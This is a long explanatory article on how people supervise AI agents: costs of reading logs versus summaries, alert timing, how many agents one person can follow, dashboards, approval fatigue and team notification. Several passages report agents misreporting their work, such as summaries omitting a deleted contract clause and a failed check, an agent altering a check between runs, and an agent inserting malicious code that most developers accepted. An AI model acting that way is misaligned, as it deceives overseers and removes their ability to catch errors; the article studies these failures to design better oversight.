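| Deleted the client's right to cancel | "Simplified the terms from nine clauses to eight" |
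| Replaced a formula in Ben's spreadsheet with a typed number | Not at all |

Each log entry is 30 words, each summary line is 20, and Ana reads 238 words a minute. If she reads the whole log, she has a 70 per cent chance of spotting each consequential action. If she opens a link from the summary to the log, it takes her two minutes and she always finds the problem, if there is one. Each item she misses takes an hour to fix later. All these numbers except the reading speed are made up, so only the pattern matters.

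| What Ana does | Reading time | Items missed, on average | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full log | 50 min | 1.8 | 108 min | 158 min |
| Reads the summary alone | 1 min | 3 | 180 min | 181 min |
| Reads a summary with links, opens none | 1 min | 3 | 180 min | 181 min |
| Opens two links at random | 5 min | 2.6 | 156 min | 161 min |
| Opens all ten links | 21 min | 1 | 60 min | 81 min |
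| Opens three links that the software has flagged | 7 min | 0 | 0 min | 7 min |

Reading the full log is better here than reading the summary alone, but only because missed items waste so much time. If a missed item wasted less than about 41 minutes, Ana would do better to read only the summary and accept the misses.

The links help only if she opens them. Even if she opens all ten, she misses the replaced formula, because no line describes it and therefore none links to it.

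Opening a link is worthwhile when the chance that the line hides a problem, multiplied by the time lost if the problem is missed, exceeds the time it takes to look. Here, looking takes two minutes and missing a problem loses sixty, so the threshold is one chance in thirty. Ana should open every link, because two of the ten lines hide a problem, but she doesn't know that. If the summary reads smoothly and she guesses that one line in a hundred is misleading, she expects two minutes of looking to save her only 36 seconds, so she reasonably leaves the links unopened.

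So the summary has to give Ana a reason to look. In the last row of the table, software compares the summary with the log and the changed files. It marks one line "check ended with an error" and another "one clause deleted", and it adds a line for a change the agent left out. This is the ideal case, with no false alarms. Each false alarm would take another two minutes of her time, and after enough of them she would stop opening the links.

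The last two rows rely on a layered report, with a short account at the top, the evidence for each line beneath it, and the full log at the bottom. Long and colleagues' tool already stores its records in layers like these. The layers are easy to build, but deciding which entries belong at the top is much harder.

### When the links are there and people still miss the error

In their last experiment, Microsoft's researchers asked twelve new participants to judge answers from Magentic-UI, half of which were wrong, using either the ordinary trace or a version with an added checklist. Selecting a requirement or an assumption in the checklist took the reader to the matching screenshot and text.

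Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the checklist, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Their overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the checklist and 73 per cent with the trace, but that difference is too small to mean much with 12 people. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the checklist, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

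The checklist's design may explain this. It put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it was not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks raised people's confidence, which in the worked example would make a reader less likely to open the link. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

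Opening it may not be enough, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents' work on tasks with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found the defects much more often on some than on others.

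A useful link must therefore lead to evidence that could contradict the claim. For "Checked all discounts", that would be the output of the check, including its error message. A link to the step where the agent said it would check them would make the claim look just as well supported and mislead Ana further.

### Building the report from the log

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes building reports for reviewers in this way. Reviewers of a pull request would get short extracts from the agent's trajectory, along with the diff and the agent's description that they already see.

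Estes and colleagues started with seven things reviewers want to know, which Pascarella and colleagues had derived from 900 review discussions between people. They added four that recur in research on code written by AI: verification, impact, whether the description matches the code, and provenance. They then rated how well a trajectory could meet each need, using "directly" when it records the information itself and "partly" when it records signals that a reviewer has to interpret.

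| What the reviewer needs to know | What the software would extract | Can a trajectory answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Would another solution be better? | Edits the agent abandoned or reversed, and the checks that followed | Partly |
| Have I understood the change? | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit it kept | Partly |
| Why did the agent make it? | The same stated reasoning | Partly |
| How does it fit the surrounding code? | Files the agent read but didn't change, and search results it never opened | Partly |
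| Is the change necessary? | Whether the agent saw something fail before its first edit | Partly |
| Does it need specialist expertise? | Nothing | Not at all |
| Should it be several smaller changes? | Edits grouped by the goal they served, and files that served none | Partly |
| What evidence is there that it works? | Checks after the last edit, who wrote them, and their results | Partly |
| What else does it affect, and is it complete? | Whether the agent looked for other uses of the code it edited, and any requirements it never acted on | Partly |
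| Does the description match the work? | Claims in the final message, compared with recorded events | Partly |
| Which AI produced it, and from what request? | The agent, the model and the task prompt | Directly |

Even a direct answer doesn't settle the reviewer's decision. Knowing which model wrote the code, for example, doesn't show whether the code is right.

The software would work as follows:

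1. It numbers every step in the trajectory and sorts the steps into types, such as searches, edits, reversals and test runs.
2. It notes which commands failed and which tests didn't pass.
3. Fixed rules select the steps that bear on each need, leaving out anything the diff already shows.
4. Every item in the extract cites the steps it came from. A separate check confirms that those steps exist and contain the quoted text, command or file path.
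5. The software labels the agent's own reasoning as its explanation, so that a reviewer won't take it for an observed fact.
6. It removes passwords and other private material before anyone posts the extract.

In an agent's ordinary message, "the function was unsafe" and "the tests passed" look like the same kind of statement. The extract's labels would mark the first as the agent's explanation and the second as a recorded result. The extract would also show whether the tests belonged to the project or were a script the agent wrote for itself. Estes and colleagues stress this because a change can pass its tests and still be wrong, and an agent may alter a check between runs.

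Because the rules work from the log, the agent can't hide a failed check by leaving it out of its message. The method is therefore strongest against omissions and false claims about recorded events, and weaker where someone has to interpret the events. The citation check would catch an invented quotation, but it doesn't test whether the cited step supports the conclusion. Fixed rules can compare "tests pass" with the test results but can't assess a vaguer claim, so Estes and colleagues suggest that a small language model might pick out specific claims to check, though it could make mistakes of its own.

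The extract is supposed to be short enough to read beside the diff, but ten of the eleven needs could each produce several items, so for a long run someone still has to choose which to include. The proposal is also specific to code. Ana's proposals and contracts have no test suite, so a report on them would have less hard evidence, although the failed discount check would still appear.

Estes and colleagues have not tested any of this with reviewers. They have shown what an extract might look like for one recorded run, and they plan an experiment in which people review real agent-written pull requests with the diff alone, the raw trajectory, or the extracts. The main measure will be how often reviewers approve a change that is wrong. They will also measure comprehension, reviewing time and whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy.

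## When should agents interrupt people, and how many can one person follow?

Even a short, accurate report takes some of Ana's attention, which she may need for something else. Suppose she is writing a difficult letter to a client while one agent updates proposals, another checks contracts and a third compares suppliers. She won't finish the letter if they alert her whenever anything happens, but if they never alert her, she may discover at lunchtime that one of them stopped at half past nine to ask a question.

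### When is an alert worth the interruption?

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) proposed that software should interrupt someone when the expected harm from delaying a message exceeds the expected harm from interrupting. They first presented this rule in 1999, with email and pagers in mind, but it suits any kind of message.

To estimate how much time Ana would lose to an interruption, the software lists what she might be doing, multiplies the time she would lose in each case by the probability of that case, and adds the results. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that she is concentrating on the letter and would lose ten minutes, and a 30 per cent chance that she is clearing routine email and would lose one. The expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or 7.3 minutes.

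The cost of delay depends on when Ana would have looked anyway. If messages lose value at a steady rate, the rule is:

net value of an alert = (loss per minute × minutes until she would look) − expected cost of interruption

Someone who checks on her agents every five minutes therefore needs few alerts. The following example, with made-up numbers, applies the rule to Ana, who would next check in half an hour.

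| What has happened | Cost of waiting 30 minutes | Net value of an alert | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can't continue without an answer, and each idle minute costs Ana half a minute | 15 minutes | +7.7 minutes | Alert her |
| An agent has finished, but nobody needs the result until the afternoon, so each minute's delay costs a tenth of a minute | 3 minutes | −4.3 minutes | Wait |
| An agent is about to email a price to the client. There is a 5% chance that the price is wrong, and correcting the mistake would take five hours | 15 minutes | +7.7 minutes | Alert her before it sends the email |

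If the blocked agent has 20 minutes of other work to do, the decision changes. It is then idle for only the last ten minutes of the half hour, so waiting counts as a loss of five minutes and the alert isn't yet worthwhile.

The risky step doesn't fit the simple formula, because the loss comes all at once, when the email goes out. An alert a minute later is worth much less. Horvitz and colleagues' more general version handles such cases by comparing the best thing a person could do now with the best thing they could still do later. The calculation also assumes that Ana would spot the wrong price if the agent asked her. If she would approve it anyway, the alert takes 7.3 minutes without preventing the mistake.

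The agent could also stop before every risky step and wait for Ana's approval, which prevents the mistake but leaves the agent blocked until she answers. *Relic* (2026) describes this trade-off in a system where one person supervises many agents at once. While evaluators were reading a summary or considering a decision, other agents carried on working. Pausing all the agents gave the evaluators control, but limited the agents to the speed at which a person could decide. For Ana, it makes more sense to pause the email and let the agent carry on with the other proposals.

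### What an interruption costs

Ten minutes is a modest estimate for difficult work. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, cite research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If Ana lost 30 minutes whenever an alert broke her concentration, the expected loss would rise to 21.3 minutes and none of the three alerts in the table would be worthwhile. Bui and Evangelopoulos also cite a study of 17 developers which found that interrupting yourself can be more disruptive than being interrupted, so silencing every alert may not help Ana much if she then keeps stopping to check.

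*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey by Rosenthal and colleagues, who found that phone interruptions bother some users more than others. Some people don't mind being interrupted at work, while others find it very disruptive. A single setting for a whole office will therefore be wrong for many people in it.

Software can estimate how disruptive an interruption would be only by observing people. Horvitz and colleagues' design used the calendar, the time of day, keyboard and mouse activity, and sound from a microphone in the office. For programmers, Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest less intrusive signals, such as the pace of editing, idle time and recently dismissed messages. They would also restrict where sensitive data goes.

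Better timing seems to help. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study of code suggestions in which software learned from developers' responses how long to wait before showing one. Developers accepted 18.6 per cent of suggestions, up from 4.9 per cent. Declining a code suggestion has few consequences, though, so these results may not apply to an agent that can't continue without an answer.

Bui and Evangelopoulos then looked for such judgement in the public documentation of five widely used coding agents. They found no evidence that any of the agents calculated how much an interruption would disrupt a developer, or could choose to stay silent. Several could start work on a schedule or in response to a project event, but that is different from deciding when to interrupt someone. A product may do more than its documentation describes, but a team choosing one can't assume that it will interrupt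 people at suitable times.

### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers asked this question about robots more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, define this as the time a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to bring its performance back up. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the name *fan-out* to the number of robots that one person can operate at once. A common form of the equation is:

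fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot runs unattended, the person has time to deal with the others, and the 1 counts the robot itself.

How many coding agents one person can follow depends mostly on how carefully they check the work. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, an average request took 4.3 minutes. If Ana spends one minute glancing at the closing message and typing her next instruction, her fan-out is 4.3 ÷ 1 + 1, or about five agents. If she spends ten minutes reading everything an average prompt produces, it is 4.3 ÷ 10 + 1, or about 1.4. Someone who says they run five agents may therefore be reading little of what the agents produce.

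Even with a realistic interaction time, the formula overestimates how many agents one person can follow, because it ignores the time people take to switch between agents and the time agents wait for attention. Suppose Ana's agents run for 12 minutes on average and she needs three minutes to deal with each one. The formula gives 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or five agents. But if she also needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing, each interaction takes five minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.4.

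Two agents may also need Ana at the same moment, and the second then waits until she has dealt with the first. A standard queueing calculation shows the effect. It assumes that run times and interaction times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that every agent that needs her stops until she has dealt with it.

| Agents | Number working at any moment, on average | Average wait for Ana's attention | Share of Ana's time they take |
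|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 min | 29% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 min | 54% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 min | 73% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 6.2 min | 86% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 9.7 min | 94% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 23.1 min | Over 99% |

Going from three agents to five adds only half an agent's worth of work, but it nearly triples the wait and leaves Ana almost no time for her letter. The average number working can't exceed 2.4, however many agents she starts, because she can restart only one every five minutes. The best way to raise that limit is to shorten the interactions or give agents longer jobs.

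Experiments with robots showed a similar levelling off. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people directing Olsen and Wood's simulated search robots gained little from more than about eight. Olsen and Wood expected the number to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 study found some tasks with no such limit, so we can't assume that the figure of eight applies to coding agents.

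More recent work suggests that the formula is too optimistic for another reason. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out that neglect time combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, but the number a person achieves also depends on the operator's judgment of that ability. In their study, the two most common models overestimated fan-out. Ana's agent may be able to work safely for an hour, but if she doesn't trust it and checks every five minutes, she gets little benefit from that ability. If she trusts it too much, she may leave it stuck for most of the hour.

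Supervising several agents can also be tiring, which the formula leaves out. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel "mentally fried" from trying to follow several fast-moving agents. The evidence is anecdotal, but exhaustion lowers a person's fan-out for the rest of the day.

### Which question should the person answer first?

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) proved in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that, when several agents are waiting, no urgency score based on each agent's situation alone always gives the best order for answering their questions.

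For example, suppose Ana can answer one question every ten minutes. The supplier agent has ten minutes of other work left, and its task loses 1 point for every ten minutes of delay. The contract agent has 20 minutes of other work left, and its task loses 3 points for every ten minutes of delay. Ana should answer the supplier agent first, even though its task is less important, because she can still reach the contract agent before it runs out of work, so neither task is delayed.

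Adding the proposal agent, which is in exactly the same position as the contract agent, moves the supplier agent's question from first place to last, even though nothing about the supplier agent has changed. If Ana still starts with the supplier agent, one of the two important tasks finishes ten minutes late, a penalty of 3 points. If she leaves the supplier agent until last, it finishes 20 minutes late, a penalty of 2 points.

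In the model that Wang and colleagues built, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time. The more often a search fails, the less likely it is that the answer is in the records at all. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer and *a* is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failures:

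chance that the next search succeeds = p × a × (1 − a)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

With *p* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the chances for the first four searches are 30, 21, 14 and 8 per cent, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent does that work, whereas every search takes up the agent's own time. The alert rule advised against disturbing Ana while an agent had other things to do, but the software can follow both if asking and alerting are separate actions. The agent can add its question to a list straight away, and the software can alert Ana only when the agent is about to run out of work. If the agent finds the answer before then, it withdraws the question without taking up her time.

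Wang and colleagues' method scores pairs of tasks by how much they delay each other when both need the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the best possible and 18 to 31 per cent lower than with three common rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with real language-model agents doing procurement tasks.

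These results generously assume that the software knows the chance that each search will succeed, that people always answer correctly, and that every answer takes the same amount of time. Real questions can be unclear, and Ana may need to read half a contract before she can reply. The finding about scores is more useful than the exact savings because it applies to any tool that ranks each agent's question separately.

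### What developers miss when they run several agents

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most used two to four, and eight of the 14 said three was typical. They started extra agents mainly to fill the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for one. They estimated that they did 45.3 per cent of their coding with several agents, 48.6 per cent with one and 6.1 per cent with none.

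Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups missed things when they turned away, even briefly. They described four signals that made them step in:

- the agent had finished
- it had asked a question
- it had hit an error
- it was taking much longer than expected

Agents' questions and errors needed an immediate response, but they were the signals developers missed most consistently. To tell whether an agent was still working, developers watched for a spinning icon or a blinking dot to stop. One described returning to a session and finding that "it's stuck there", and another called these delays "wasting my agent's time". A third went back to an earlier window and couldn't remember what they had told the agent to do.

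Most of them tried to prevent these problems before starting. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't edit the same files. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one at a time. Seven kept written notes of decisions and results so that they could resume a session later.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support these habits. Its planning screen analyses a list of tasks, warns when two will change the same file or one depends on another's result, and suggests which agent should do each task. Its log has three layers: a raw record of everything the agent did, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a line or two for the dashboard. A language model writes the two shorter layers, and the developer can open the fuller ones when a summary isn't enough.

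The dashboard sorts tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A card blinks yellow and shows a one-line explanation when its agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. When an agent says it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result. The task moves to "Done" only after the developer confirms it.

Sixteen developers then tried ParallelPilot in an 80-minute session. Each had 20 minutes for six tickets (small, specified coding jobs) with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six tickets on a different project with only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They could run several Copilot sessions at once in both conditions. Half used ParallelPilot first, and the researchers also varied which project each person worked on with ParallelPilot. Ratings in the table are out of seven.

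| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not |
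| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Felt that their interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Participants finished 63 per cent more tickets a minute with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 finished all six, compared with eight without it. Fourteen also preferred it to their usual setup. But their sense of control, trust in the output and confidence in delegating did not improve significantly. Nine participants saw no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' work, while four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three with their usual setup.

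The dashboard was much better at alerting participants that an agent needed them than at showing what the agent was doing. Some thought the summaries had even made them less familiar with the work. Without the tool, they had to reconstruct each agent's progress whenever they switched windows, which was tedious but helped them remember it. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

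The increase in speed also doesn't account for reviewing code, handling pull requests or merging the agents' changes, because participants didn't have to do any of these. The researchers checked that finished tickets matched real changes in the code, but didn't measure how accurately people verified the work or how well they understood it. Reviewing three agents' code properly could easily take longer than the time saved. Participants also watched a five-minute introduction to the tool and its methods, and the experiment tested everything together, so it can't show how much the dashboard contributed. People whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to have larger increases in finished tickets. Better ratings for monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not with finishing more. With 16 people this is only a hint, but keeping agents out of each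 other's way may matter more for output than watching them.

### Waits that are too short to use

People can fill the time while an agent works by running more agents. Pu and colleagues instead tried to make staying with one agent more worthwhile. Their Sidecar panel shows decisions that the agent has made without asking. They studied waits of several seconds to a few minutes, which are too long to watch comfortably and too short to do much else.

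In interviews, 12 daily users of agents said it was hard to plan around these waits. One said that a task could take "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven said they looked at their phones or social media. People who switched away still had to keep both tasks in mind, because the agent might stop or ask something at any moment. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last, to help people decide whether to leave, but the predictions weren't accurate enough.

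In an experiment, 16 people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Eight made short promotional videos and the other eight built small web tools. Waits lasted a little over a minute in both conditions. Participants left the agent's browser tab less often with Sidecar. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how fragmented their attention felt was 3 with Sidecar and 6 without, and their median rating for progress made while waiting was 5 with Sidecar and 2 without. Six people discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working.

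However, mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their own task. But suggestions about steps too far ahead were a burden, and a quick succession of them left one person in a "loop" of planning for steps that hadn't happened yet. Many also found themselves watching Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so a display that keeps changing can take a lot of attention even when, like this one, it never pops up or requires a response.

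Participants did only one task at a time, in a short session with little at stake. Someone running four agents might find Sidecar less welcome, because they would have four streams of suggestions to ignore. Sidecar also encourages people to stay with an agent, while ParallelPilot makes it easier to leave one alone. If Ana doesn't yet know what she wants from the proposal, it probably makes sense for her to stay with the agent. She can more safely leave it alone with a well-specified job, such as putting the new price into 14 documents.

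### When approval becomes a habit

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or delete a file. Each request is reasonable on its own, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear down scrutiny until people approve them by reflex. People also come to trust the software too much and stop keeping track of the task themselves, so they no longer notice the software's mistakes. Eventually they may lose the skill to judge its work. All of this can happen long before anything visibly fails.

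An approval rate can't show how often people approve without looking. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and two of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads every request and refuses those two approves 98 per cent, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent. To tell the two reviewers apart, a team would have to know which requests deserved a refusal.

Long and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the code, and they reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Accepting code isn't the same as approving a permission request, but both require a person to stop and read something before finishing the job.

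The alert rule doesn't account for this problem because it treats each interruption separately. An unnecessary request takes Ana only a few seconds, but it also makes her a little less likely to read the next one. Teams therefore have a good reason to approve harmless actions in advance. If the agent may read anything in the project folder without asking but must always ask before it emails a client, Ana sees a request perhaps twice a day and has some reason to read it. The request should also be specific enough for her to check what she is approving, such as "Send the proposal to the client at $52,000?" rather than "Allow the agent to use email?"

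### Batches, queues, displays and held questions

An agent that doesn't interrupt Ana still has to put its message somewhere. Designers have four main options, and each can fail differently.

| Approach | Where it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Batching: combine several messages into one alert | Routine progress and finished tasks | An urgent message waits for the rest, or Ana approves the whole batch after reading the first item |
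| Priority queue: show the most important question first | Several agents waiting for one person | Less important questions never reach the top, and a wrong score buries an urgent one |
| Peripheral display: show each agent's status at the edge of the screen | Checking progress without opening anything | Ana misses a change while she concentrates, or keeps glancing over |
| Held questions: keep them until she returns | Questions that don't stop the work | The agent runs out of other work and sits idle, or continues on a wrong guess |

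Under the alert rule, messages that don't justify an interruption individually may justify one together. In the earlier example, each finished task lost three minutes of value while it waited, which didn't justify a 7.3-minute interruption. Three such tasks lose nine minutes, so a combined alert is just worth sending if it takes slightly longer to read and interrupts Ana for eight minutes. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values like this can exaggerate the benefit when the messages are about the same thing. For example, if three agents have all stopped because the spreadsheet is locked, Ana learns almost everything from the first message.

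In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) combine the other approaches in a proposed design for agents that work in the background while a person does something else. They argue that a task may run for hours but should need only seconds of attention at a time. The person should be able to give the agent a goal, change a setting or check its progress without reading back through a conversation.

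In Orvlet, a prototype by Jin and colleagues, each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention, and opens into a card with a few controls when the person points at it. If the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge of the screen without moving the typing cursor, and stays there until the person reads or dismisses it. Jin and colleagues also want the interface to show when the software can't determine a task's state, which would keep a card from displaying "running" when the agent has crashed.

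*Calm Agent* is a position paper, and Jin and colleagues have not tested Orvlet with users. Their examples include playing music, showing the time in two cities and comparing share prices, where a missed update does little harm. A faded label would be a poor way to warn Ana that an agent was about to change a signed contract. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that grouping requests can delay urgent decisions and that giving one task priority can hide the others. They also note that someone who ignores a notification hasn't necessarily asked for fewer of them, so software that learns from Ana's silence may wrongly send her fewer.

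None of these studies compared the four approaches with each other. For Ana's three agents, a mixture looks sensible. An agent should interrupt her before a step that would be hard to undo. It should post its other questions quietly as soon as they arise, and alert her only when it is about to run out of work. Finished tasks can wait in the display until she looks or there are enough to justify one message.

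Held questions need the most care overnight. If the agent stops at seven in the evening to ask which price applies to an old customer, it loses the whole night, but if it guesses, Ana may come back to 14 documents that depend on the guess. It could finish the documents that don't depend on the answer, draft the others using the most likely assumption, and put that assumption at the top of its message. Ana then has one question to answer in the morning and can see which files the answer will change.

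## Who on a team should hear about an agent's work?

Ana expects to hear from her agents because she started them. Ben and Carla didn't start them, but they depend on files the agents edit. Notifying everyone of every change would overwhelm the team, while notifying only Ana could leave Carla with a page that shows last week's price. The team has to decide who hears about which changes, and when.

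### Focus and nimbus

An early answer came from virtual reality research. In *A Spatial Model of Interaction in Large Virtual Environments*, Benford and Fahlen (1993) wanted to let large groups mingle in a simulated space without everyone hearing everyone else. They thought formal turn-taking was too rigid, and compared it to gagging people at a meeting and ungagging them when their turn came.

In their model, each person or object has a *focus*, the area it attends to, and a *nimbus*, the area over which it projects its presence. A third area, the *aura*, determines which objects can interact at all, so the computer doesn't have to compare every possible pair. Once two auras meet, the rule is:

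A's awareness of B = some function of A's focus on B and B's nimbus on A

Both sides therefore have some control. A listener can turn away, and a speaker can step onto a virtual podium that extends their nimbus across a lecture hall. Awareness can also be one-sided, since the podium doesn't help the speaker hear the audience.

Benford and Fahlen let designers choose the function. Their simplest version, for a text chat program, has three outcomes. If B is in A's focus and A is in B's nimbus, A receives B's messages. If only one of these is true, the program notifies A that B is speaking nearby but doesn't show the words. If neither is true, A gets nothing.

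Suppose an agent changes the annual price in a spreadsheet that Ben maintains. Ben watches for any change to the sheet. Ana sees its prices only through her proposal, which draws on it. Carla typed one of its figures into her summary weeks ago and hasn't opened the sheet since. The agent's software reports only to the person who started the run.

| Person | Is the edit in their focus? | Are they in the agent's nimbus? | What they learn |
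|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No, she is watching the proposal | Yes, she started the agent | The agent is working in the spreadsheet |
| Ben | Yes, he watches the whole sheet | No | Something is active in his sheet |
| Carla | No | No | Nothing |

Nobody receives the new price. If the agent's nimbus also covered the owner of every file it edits, Ben would get the full account. If it covered everyone whose work uses the file, Carla would at least get a notice, which might prompt her to look.

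In a virtual room, people mostly adjust their focus and nimbus by moving and turning, without thinking about it. An agent doesn't turn towards a colleague, so somebody has to configure its nimbus. Usually Ana or the company that sells the agent will do this, and neither has to correct Carla's page.

A project folder also has no distances to measure. Sandor, Bogdan and Bowers (1997), in *Aether*, credit Rodden with solving this in 1996 by applying the model to a graph of connected objects. In their system, files, people and computer agents are points in such a graph, joined by relations such as "contains" or "has open". Objects and links weaken nimbus as it spreads from its source, though some links can strengthen it. The system also takes time into account, so a change that is important today may count for little in a month.

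For example, suppose the price edit starts with a strength of 10, a formula link uses up 2, and each step up or down the folder structure uses up 5 (these numbers are invented). The edit reaches Ana's proposal through one formula, with a strength of 8. It can reach Carla's page only by going up to the shared folder and down again, which leaves nothing. Carla's page depends on the price only because she once copied the number, and the network can't show that dependency unless somebody records it. If somebody had recorded it as a link that used up 2, like a formula, the edit would reach her page with a strength of 8 too.

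### Earlier experience with feeds and bots

Software teams had a similar problem well before AI agents, because their tools could publish every change as an event. Treude and Storey (2010), in *Awareness 2.0*, studied how developers combined event feeds with dashboards for whole projects, teams and individuals. They found that the line between high-level and low-level awareness was often unclear, which makes it hard to give managers only the overview and programmers only the details. The same is true of the price change, which is one cell among hundreds to Ben but may be the most important fact on Carla's page. Fritz (2010), in *Staying Aware of Relevant Feeds in Context*, proposed showing relevant feed items inside the program where developers work, so that they wouldn't have to read through everything new.

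Bots, programs that make routine edits or comments automatically, added to the volume. According to *Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), Wikipedia requires a bot to have "bot" in its username and a page that explains what it does, and any member of the community can turn it off. Wikipedia also flags approved bots so that editors can hide bot edits from the list of recent changes.

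Hiding these edits saves attention but removes a check. Suppose 20 editors skim the list independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of catching a given bad edit. Together they have a 64 per cent chance. If 16 of them hide bot edits, the other four have only a 19 per cent chance of catching a bad bot edit. One person who reads every bot edit carefully and catches 70 per cent of the bad ones would do better than all 20. These figures are made up, and in practice each editor may leave the checking to the others. A team can hide an agent's routine edits from most people more safely if a named person still reads them.

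Wessel and colleagues interviewed 21 maintainers, contributors and bot developers about bots that take part in pull requests on open-source projects, for example by running tests or checking code style. The interviewees described 25 kinds of problem. Twelve interviewees mentioned noise, more than any other problem. They complained about bots that wrote too much, acted too often, or did things nobody had asked for. Four mentioned bots impersonating developers, which would defeat a filter like Wikipedia's.

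Wessel and colleagues also cite a study by Peng and Ma in which people wanted different things from a bot that notifies possible reviewers. Project owners wanted it to be simple and stable, contributors wanted it to be transparent, and reviewers wanted it to be selective. In another study they cite, a bot that proposed updates to the outside code a project relies on often overwhelmed maintainers with notifications, and they merged only a third of its proposals. Many projects try several bots of this kind and frequently switch between them, according to *Dependency management bots in open-source systems*.

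These interviews show what annoys people, but not how much time they lose to it. Wessel and colleagues also found some participants by searching for people who had posted about bots, and those people may have had stronger opinions than most.

In *Bots for Pull Requests*, 32 practitioners helped design remedies. They imagined a separate place for bot activity on the pull request page, and a mediator bot that would summarise what the other bots had done. The separate place has the same weakness as Wikipedia's flag, because people can stop looking at it. The mediator adds another summary, which can leave out something important.

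Software could instead hold back poor comments before anyone sees them. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an agent that reviews pull requests, and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36.4 per cent and rejected 56.3 per cent, and the rest led to discussion. The study covered only comments that got replies, about 9 per cent of those CodeRabbit made on code in the selected projects, so the overall rejection rate could be quite different.

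Lin and colleagues then trained small models to predict rejections. The best scored 76 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of rejected comments a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If those two rates were equal, out of every 100 comments the filter would hold back about 43 of the 56 that developers would have rejected and about 14 of the other 44. That might be acceptable for remarks about coding style, but it would be a poor way to handle warnings about a contract.

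### An agent in the team chat

Most of these bots did narrow jobs in one place. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, an agent built at Google with a much wider reach. It used its own account to take part in team chats, documents, code repositories and bug trackers. It responded when people tagged it but could also act unprompted, for example by filing a bug that people had been discussing. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it produced over 11,000 responses.

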